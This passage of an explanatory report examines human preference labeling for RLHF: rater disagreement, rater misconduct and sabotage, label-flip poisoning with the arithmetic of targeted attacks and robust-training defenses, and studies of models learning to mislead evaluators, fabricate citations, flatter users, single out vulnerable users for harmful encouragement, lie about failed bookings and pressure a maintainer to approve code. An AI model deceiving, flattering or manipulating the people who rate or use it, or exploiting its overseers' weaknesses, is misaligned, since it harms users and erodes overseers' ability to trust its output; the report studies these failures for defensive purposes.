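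A developer has to collect different data to measure the shares directly. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies and passing lapses, such as those from fatigue. Lasting differences between raters are sometimes plain error. In one of their examples, a rater with medical knowledge always says yes when asked whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, while a rater without it may always say no. Their model also allows for tasks in which each rater has their own truth, and they provide a test of whether a shared truth or separate truths better fit a given set of labels.

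Ordinary preference labels cannot provide even this much. If a question splits raters 50 to 50, perhaps everyone is guessing. Perhaps half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Or perhaps nobody has a preference and the form forced them to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices look identical in all three cases. Two additions separate them. A "no preference" button identifies the third case. Asking the same person twice separates the first two, through the formula

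$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here D_different is how often two different raters disagree, D_same is how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, and τ measures lasting disagreement between people, from 0 to 1. Suppose different raters disagree 27% of the time, roughly the rate among OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers, and a rater who sees a pair again reverses their choice 15% of the time (an invented figure). Then 12 of the 27 points come from lasting differences between people, and 15 come from raters being inconsistent with themselves. The formula also holds for averages over a category of tasks, so a developer does not need many repeats of any one question. About a thousand repeated pairs would be enough to estimate D_same to within roughly two points.

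The formula assumes that raters answer afresh the second time. If they remember their first choice, it will overstate lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, and they do not claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values worth respecting. The 12 points also include disagreement from raters who consistently misread what they are judging or who are under a standing bribe.

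### When the values themselves change

So far we have assumed that the rater's values stay fixed while the developer tries to measure them. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, describes two problems that arise when AI systems can change those values.

The first is accidental. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. A helpful AI might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, entertainment that part of their mind cannot resist, or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that tries hard to learn what someone most wants could, in effect, be searching for the inputs on which that person's judgment fails.

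The second problem is that people may deliberately use AI systems to push other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai argues that attack is easier than defense, because an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has been persuaded. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also prevent people from learning.

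Dai argues that a person's value judgments probably make sense only within a limited range of situations and become close to random outside it. This is his answer to the objection that values cannot be wrong because they are the standard by which we judge everything else. He thinks it would be odd to call the random part someone's real values. A second objection is that people can reason explicitly and notice when a gut reaction leads somewhere strange. This is a safeguard, but intuition and reasoning can also go wrong together, as when people argue themselves into what they already wanted to believe.

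*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this issue mathematically by letting the AI's actions change the person's reward function. In its main example, an AI can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. The first showing scores −100 because Bob objects to it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing scores +100. By the third showing the total is +100, so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur scores highest by converting him.

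Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such an AI and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or risks making the AI too cautious to be useful. They see standard RLHF as similar to scoring everything by the person's final values. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so if the answer has changed the rater's standards, the rater scores it by the new ones.

### Telling persuasion from compromise

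A rater who changes their mind may have learned something. If every change counted as tampering, training raters would count as an attack. The following tests are meant to distinguish learning from tampering, but most of them fail on a simple case.

Asking whether the rater approves of the change afterward would miss any manipulation that succeeds completely, because a converted rater like Bob approves wholeheartedly.

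Asking whether the rater would have approved of the change beforehand protects the original Bob. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, this test would require the AI to keep him one. It would also protect a rater's prejudice against a dialect from any evidence that its speakers make sense.

A third test is whether the change would have happened without the AI. Carroll and colleagues point out that this test leaves no room for the AI to help people improve on where they were already heading. It also has little meaning for a rater, whose job is to read what the AI writes.

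Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is a stricter test. Every version of the person that the AI could bring about must consider the AI's behavior at least as good as inaction. Influence that passes this test is very hard to object to. In Bob's case, though, only inaction passes, and the same would probably be true for most contested questions that raters face.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI overrides a person's goals when it puts the person in a situation where their behavior serves those goals badly. To apply this definition, the developer would already need to know the goals, which is the original difficulty. The definition also has the strange consequence, which they acknowledge, that an AI overrides someone if it could make them perfectly rational but doesn't.

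All of these tests look at what the person ends up valuing, but the mathematics may never be enough to decide whether the influence counts as a failure. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look welcome if the story changes and the numbers stay the same, for example if the conspiracy content becomes piano lessons that Bob dreads and later loves.

A more practical test is whether the method of influence would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. A bribe or a threat would have, but a correct proof would not, and a relevant fact usually would not. Courts similarly treat a juror who takes money to vote guilty as compromised, even if the defendant did it. This test has gaps too, since a model can present true facts selectively or with more confidence than they deserve. Its advantage is that a security team can check for payments, threats and private messages without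 first deciding what the rater ought to value.

### A procedure for writing the requirement

The distinction becomes usable if the developer applies it to the separate questions within a rating task, since most tasks contain both kinds:

1. Break the task into questions that a rater could answer one at a time.
2. For each question, ask whether someone could write down the correct answer, and where it comes from, before any rater sees the item.
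3. Try out each written rule on a few people who work separately. If their verdicts range as widely as 1 to 13 out of 30, rewrite the rule. If rewriting doesn't help, treat the question as a value judgment.
4. For a checkable question, define failure as a mismatch with the fact or rule, and let raters challenge the answer key with evidence.
5. For a value question, define failure by how the label came about. List the influences that the rater is supposed to respond to, such as the two answers, the guideline and questions to a reviewer. Pressure or payment for a particular answer is tampering, whichever answer it favors.
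6. Offer "no preference" on value questions and repeat a small share of them to the same person, so that the developer can later tell wavering from lasting disagreement.

As an example, a user asks whether to report a colleague who drinks at work, and a rater compares two replies.

| Question | Kind | Failure or tampering | Not a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law that the reply cites exist and apply? | Checkable | The label contradicts the statute, or someone changes the key to fit the labels | Challenging the key with evidence |
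| Does the reply mention a confidential helpline, as the guideline requires? | Checkable, if trial readers agree on what counts | The label contradicts the written rule | Applying the rule and objecting to it in a comment |
| Does the reply balance loyalty and safety well? | Value | Someone else chose the label, or the rater did not read the replies or answered a different question | Disagreeing with the majority, the reviewer or the developer |

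The last row also applies to the developer's staff. A reviewer who marks down a rater for an unpopular answer to a value question pressures the rater to answer differently next time, and the guideline should forbid this as firmly as it forbids bribes.

A rater might always pick the cautious reply for several reasons. The procedure does not identify the reason, but it does determine what the developer should do in each case. If the rater values caution, the developer should keep the labels. If the rater misread the guideline, they answered a different question, and the developer should clarify the guideline and ask again. If the rater took a bribe, the developer must discard the value labels and collect those judgments from someone else. Some of the discarded labels may be what the rater would have chosen unpaid, but the developer cannot tell which.

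## Careless, dishonest and hostile raters, and the damage they can do

Developers publish little about misconduct among their raters. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists who have interviewed contractors or obtained internal documents. This evidence shows what some raters do, but not how common the misconduct is.

### Documented misconduct

For the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for secretly using AI to do the work, and one described this as happening "all the time". A contractor who admitted to it shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work, and told Cox they had "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed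 two of the interviewees, said that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

A rater who pastes in a chatbot's verdict is paid for an opinion the developer could have generated itself for much less, and that opinion is recorded as human. If many raters use the same chatbot, their ratings will also share its biases, and their agreement will look like a human consensus.

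Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies. This person sometimes picked answers at random without reading them, and sometimes chose the worst one to sabotage the training. They were unsure how much difference it made, because hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous account, and Cox does not name the companies, but it shows that the same person can be careless on some tasks and hostile on others. A developer therefore can't sort its raters into fixed types.

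The other well-known case involves Scale AI, which later supplied most of the comparisons in NVIDIA's preference dataset. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024: gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers were still paid, and that some who lost their accounts came back using a VPN to hide their location. Google's projects often called for advanced degrees, but a former queue manager said nobody verified them. The manager also recalled another team "dumping" 800 spammers on theirs at once.

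Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. If that is right, Google's models may have been trained on very little of the spam. Outsiders can't tell how much got through, and Google may not have known much more.

Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through an AI-text detector, although reviewers on OpenAI projects are told not to use such detectors because they are unreliable. Spammers can evade a country ban with a VPN, but the ban still removes honest contributors, so their values are no longer represented among the raters.

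### Pay, time and training

Data workers' accounts of their pay and hours make some of this behavior easier to understand. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

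Many respondents also had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Some of what looks like carelessness in the labels probably results from how employers organize the work. In Cranor's terms, the rater may never have understood the instruction, so warning or dismissing them would not help the next person who receives the same instruction.

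The survey also suggests a motive for sabotage. About 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. Very few people with this grievance will act on it, but a background check for past crimes would not identify those who will.

A union has an interest in findings like these, and 160 people are a small part of the workforce. Higher pay doesn't remove the problem. Mercor's contractors earn more per day, on average, than the survey's median respondent, yet Mercor still has to remove people for using AI. Better pay gives a rater more to lose from being dismissed, but it also makes each faked hour more profitable.

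### What flipped labels do to a preference

The saboteur who wondered whether bad labels matter was right to doubt it, at least for sabotage spread thinly over every subject. Suppose 90% of labels favor answer A over answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Now flip a random 20% of the labels. Four-fifths of the labels for A survive, and a fifth of the labels for B turn into labels for A:

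$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The reward model still prefers A, but about half as strongly.

More generally, if someone flips a random share ε of the labels, the majority's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. In the example, the lead drops from 40 points to 24. The majority reverses only if more than half of the labels are flipped. Random clicking does less harm, because a person who clicks at random still picks the better answer half the time. If 40% of raters click at random, they do as much damage as 20% who always choose the answer they think worse.

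An attacker who cares about one topic can do far more with fewer labels. If a topic makes up 2% of the data, 1% of all labels is half the labels on that topic. Section 2's invented pipeline had 100,000 labels, so such a topic would have 2,000, of which 1,800 favor A. Flipping 1,000 of the labels that favor A leaves 800 for A and 1,200 for B.

| Corruption | Labels that favor A | Learned score gap |
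|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 1% of all labels, at random | 89.2% | 2.11 |
| 20% of all labels, at random | 74% | 1.05 |
| 1% of all labels, aimed at a topic with 2% of the data | 40% on that topic | −0.41 on that topic |

The number of raters an attacker needs depends on how the pipeline assigns tasks. If it distributes pairs at random among its 1,000 raters, each sees about two pairs on the topic, and the attacker needs more than half the workforce. If 20 specialists handle the whole topic, 12 are enough. Raters who overstate a sincere opinion to steer the result could have a similar effect without being malicious.

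Bad labels can also do harm without visibly reversing a preference on a known topic. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that a malicious rater could plant hidden behavior in a model trained with RLHF.

Accidents can corrupt more labels than a saboteur plausibly could. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed which answer was preferred in nearly half of the examples. People found it only months after release, when they inspected the data by hand.

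### Why the usual accuracy measure barely moves

Wu's own experiment helps explain how an error of that size could go unnoticed. Wu took Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, which has 160,800 training pairs, and flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, a small one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a larger one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs.

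The strength of the reward signal is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Wu estimates that this gap halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one, in addition to any errors already in the dataset. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap halves when 18.75% of labels are flipped for a preference of 90 to 10, and at no more than 25% for any preference, so the larger model tolerated more flipped labels than the formula predicts. Wu suggests that capacity helps, although two models are too few to establish a trend, and commercial reward models are usually much bigger.

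Developers usually check a reward model's pairwise accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a pair whose gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 still counts as correct. Accuracy falls only where the gap becomes so small that chance variation in training reverses it.

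The small drop also conceals changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model disagreed with its clean counterpart on about 11% of test pairs. Some of those changes turned correct answers into wrong ones, and nearly as many did the opposite. (Retraining on clean labels with a different random start would probably change some verdicts too, so the flips may not account for the full 11%.)

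Weaker scores matter once a developer uses them to choose answers or train a model. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, took the one each reward model scored highest, and graded these picks with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The picks got worse as corruption rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. But every corrupted reward model gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, where the effects could be larger.

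Statistical tests can detect the corruption. One test that compared several trained models detected it even at a corruption rate of 10%. But such tests need either repeated training or a reference model known to be clean. A developer with clean labels for the whole dataset could train that reference model, but would then have no need for the suspect labels.

### Asking the rater, or an AI, to confirm a label

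A cheaper check might be to ask raters why they chose as they did. Wu tested this with 50 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After 10 of the choices, a new page displayed the chosen answer and asked for a reason, but in four of those 10 cases it secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

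Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

People openly objected to the swap in 18 of the 200 cases. In another 69, they did not object, but their written reason fitted the answer they had originally chosen. A reviewer who carefully compared reasons with labels could therefore, in principle, have noticed something wrong in 87 cases. Of the remaining reasons, 42 fitted the swapped answer and 71 were too vague to fit either.

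The experiment shows that raters are bad at recognizing their own labels. This matters for security because asking raters to explain their labels would probably not expose changes made after collection by a software bug or a dishonest insider. Wu acknowledges that professional tools often keep both answers on screen, which could make a swap easier to notice. Wu also draws a broader conclusion, that the way a developer asks for preferences partly creates them. But participants made each choice only once, so the experiment doesn't show that their first choices were careless or unstable.

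Wu also tested whether AI judges would do better. Fifteen models each chose between answers, and Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models could still see their earlier replies, which included an explanation of the choice. When Wu had them choose without explaining, acceptance rose significantly in four models. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

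Social pressure had a much stronger effect. Wu described the models' choices correctly but told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median model switched its answer 91.4% of the time. The test included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini but none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently. Still, the result suggests another problem with raters who secretly use AI. If a rater mentions which answer they prefer, the AI may just repeat that opinion in better prose.

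### Correcting for random errors

If a developer cannot find the bad labels, it may still be able to allow for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on preference labels. Training works by reducing a penalty, or loss. Write L(A) for the loss when a label favors A, which is small if the model also favors A, and L(B) for the loss when the label favors B. If a random share ε of labels is flipped, the corrected loss for a label that favors A is

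$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A)-\varepsilon\,L(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term subtracts the influence that flipped labels have on average, and the denominator restores the original scale. Averaged over all possible flips, the result equals the loss that the true label would have produced. In the earlier example, the developer sees 74% of labels favor A and knows that ε is 20%. The correction amounts to

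$$\frac{0.74-0.20}{1-0.40}=0.90$$

This recovers the original 90%, and with it the gap of 2.20.

The correction requires more labels. Chowdhury and colleagues' upper bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels flipped, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same bound therefore takes about 2.8 times as many labels if 20% are flipped, and more than six times as many if 30% are.

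The method also assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, and that the developer knows how likely. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues try several flip rates and choose the one that works best on data held back from training. If the assumed rate is too high, training discounts sincere disagreement about values. Suppose nobody flipped anything and 26% of people sincerely prefer B. A developer who assumes a 20% flip rate will train the model as if only 10% do, because the formula treats most of the minority's labels as errors. The developer can't detect this mistake from the labels.

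In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested the correction in October on a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They flipped labels at random in a set of 19,852 comparisons. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

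| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Noise-corrected loss, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Even with the true flip rate supplied, the noise-corrected loss recovered only part of the performance lost to the flips. The last row is Luo and colleagues' own method. It first trains the model giving every label full weight, then reduces the weight of labels that the trained model strongly contradicts, and can reverse a label if the contradiction is strong enough. Another recent method did about equally well. The reliability weights also won 52.8% of the time with no added flips, so part of their advantage doesn't come from handling the added flips. It may come from handling errors already in the dataset.

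The method was much worse at identifying individual flipped labels than the win rates might suggest. It flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones, and at best half of its flags were right. Some of this is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues prove that if a flip is as likely as not, and there is only one label for a pair with a true score gap of d, then even a perfect test makes mistakes at a rate of

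$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|d|)}$$

This is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 26% for a gap of 1.05, so developers should be very reluctant to dismiss a rater because such a method flagged a few of their labels. A sincere rater with unusual values will often contradict the trained model, and the method will discount that rater's labels more than most.

### When the errors are not random

An attacker who targets one topic breaks the assumption that every label is equally likely to be flipped. On the attacked topic in the earlier example, 40% of labels favor A. If the developer corrects for a 20% flip rate, the estimate becomes (0.40 − 0.20)/0.60, or 33%, and the gap moves from −0.41 to −0.69. The correction enlarges whichever majority appears in the labels, which here is the attacker's. Correcting for the actual overall flip rate of 1% would leave the attacker's result almost unchanged.

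Simulations by Luo and colleagues show the same weakness. They made label flips depend on a feature of the answers unrelated to which was better, then measured how far each method's learned preference pointed away from the true one. The error was 0.591 for ordinary DPO, 0.592 for the noise-corrected loss and 0.566 with reliability weights, compared with 0.153 for training on the true labels. Reliability weights depend on a first round of training that gets the direction of the preference roughly right, and flips that depend on content can prevent this.

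Close calls are another weak point. In Wu's experiment, flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Honest raters also disagree most on close calls, so a hostile rater who targeted them would do more damage and attract less suspicion.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defense against attackers who deliberately choose which preference labels to flip. Before training, they calculate how much flipping each pair's label would shift the training, then remove the most influential pairs or reduce their weight, without trying to work out which labels are false. The result is the same whether or not a label has already been flipped, so an attacker cannot hide a pair by flipping it.

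The stress test of this defense flipped 30% of 160,000 labels, a deliberately severe level that was not meant to estimate real attacks. When the attack hit the most influential pairs, removing those pairs brought the model closer to one trained on clean data, cutting the distance between them from 0.155 to 0.018. An attack that steered the model toward a chosen target was much harder to stop. The best version of the defense left a distance of 0.1176, only 9.3% less than the 0.1296 left by a simpler method that just kept the model close to its starting point. An attacker interested in one small topic has no reason to choose the pairs that matter most overall.

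The mathematical guarantee covers only a simple class of models, and it holds only if the developer correctly sets an upper limit on the number of false labels. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the defense needlessly discards honest labels. The developer can't work out the limit from the labels alone, and also needs records of who supplied each one and some idea of how many of those people could be working together.

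## When the model being judged influences the judge

The raters in the last section did bad work because of low pay, poor instructions or a grudge. Even if a developer fixed these problems and employed only careful, honest experts, their labels could still make the model worse, because the model writes everything the experts read and training rewards whatever they approve. If the experts share a weakness, such as trusting any answer that quotes a source, the model can learn to exploit it without planning to and without anyone at the company wanting it to.

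### How training finds a weakness

In a simplified form of training, a model writes many answers, raters approve some of them, and the developer retrains the model to imitate the approved ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the model's wrong answers contain a made-up quotation. Raters approve 70% of the wrong answers that contain one and 40% of those that don't. Each round then multiplies the odds of a made-up quotation by 70/40, or 1.75, so after n rounds the odds are

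$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.75^{\,n}$$

After ten rounds, about 73% of wrong answers contain a made-up quotation. Raters now approve 62% of wrong answers, up from 40%, although they are as careful as at the start. In RLHF, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this down, but the reward model learns the raters' weaknesses along with their preferences.

A con artist who wants to fool bank clerks has to think of a trick, and each failed attempt risks arrest. In training, an answer that fails to convince carries no such risk, and the process can run over thousands or millions of answers. The process also requires no malice, so an analyst who starts by asking who might want to attack the system could miss it. But a con artist can plan, while training of this simple kind can only reinforce tricks that the model already produces occasionally.

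### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, then compared how well people judged the models' output before and after training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests.

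Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their output more often and judged it less accurately. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
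| Reading, public votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between two possible answers. Laziness doesn't explain it, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

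The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programming model's code was harder to read after training, so the students relied on running their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

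The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF than it looks, because its reward used no human labels. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The result shows what happens when a reward misses the same errors as the evaluators, but the researchers built that flaw into the reward themselves. The reading experiments are closer to ordinary practice because they used reward models trained on human judgments. Both tasks used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

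Newer work finds similar behavior in larger models but has trouble proving the cause. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models saved at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the later versions but not, overall, in the earlier ones. A simple grader that scored only surface features of the citations rated the later versions' output higher 86% of the time, mostly because that output contained more citations.

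One would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced, but also if it had merely taught the models to follow instructions, including ones they could not honestly carry out. Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and that prediction failed. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", since proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

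The evidence about sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, is somewhat more direct. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, was sycophantic on 36% of math problems that the researchers had made self-contradictory. It also reports that RLHF amplifies the tendency.

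More capable models may not need to find a weakness by trial and error if they can reason about who is grading them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this by giving a model opposing beliefs about what its graders prefer and seeing whether its behavior changes to match. Influence on overseers can also arise without a grader's reward. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test by the institute in which a model pressured the human maintainer of a real software project to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

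### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

Wen and colleagues studied weaknesses that many evaluators shared. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when only a few people have a weakness. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed, and users reacted badly if the chatbot mentioned the error.

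When every user was exploitable in this way, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and told users that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could tell the groups apart using the background on the user included in each conversation, even when that background did not describe the user as gullible.

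In the invented labeling pipeline, an attacker who controlled 1% of all labels could reverse the model's preference on a small topic. The same thing happens here without an attacker. Feedback from the sensible majority doesn't offset feedback from the exploitable minority, because the model learns to treat the two groups as separate cases. The problem also doesn't show up in averages. When 2% of users were exploitable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model.

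The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting but did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also used another AI system to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

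Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users, so their experiment shows what training does when such users exist, not how common they are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from psychologically harmed users that found high rates of sycophantic messages. This suggests that the vulnerable minority is real, but it doesn't show that any chatbot had learned to single them out.

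### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

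Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

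The trial with users was a poor check on the training, because both relied largely on the same kind of people saying whether they liked a reply. Any weakness that had distorted the clicks would have distorted the trial as well. The expert testers were more independent, but no procedure required the company to act on their unease. The company could also have tested for sycophancy before launch, but it had no such test, even though staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

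In response, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or personality block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and consider an extra test phase with volunteers. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the episode how much of the problem came from the clicks.

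### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines a weakness in human judges that a model can benefit from without special training. People who know that an AI system is usually right tend to look for reasons to believe it.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI system, which they knew was usually but not always right. It had answered three-quarters of these questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by AI, one for each possible answer. Some also knew they could earn a bonus if their way of questioning the AI proved useful.

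Talking to the AI raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its original answers. The bonus made no significant difference, and neither did the two arguments overall.

Beating 75% is hard because the overseer has to reject wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. Suppose the AI answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong. An overseer who catches ten of those errors but also rejects 12 of the 75 right answers scores 73%, which is lower than the 75% they would get by accepting every answer.

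The second study gave people more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The answers were again right three times in four. Half of the freelancers also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. This half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Poor guidance may partly explain the result, since experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

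Researching the question also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if the claim did not settle the question. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

These results conflict with a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI system outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong, and a repeat of the experiment showed a larger difference. The longer conversations may not have caused the errors, since people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. But the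 pattern is consistent with participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's suggestion. That strategy beats the AI alone only while people know things the AI doesn't, so its advantage should shrink as models improve. The reanalysis found no such pattern on reading questions, so the earlier success there may have had another cause.

### Defenses and the evidence for them

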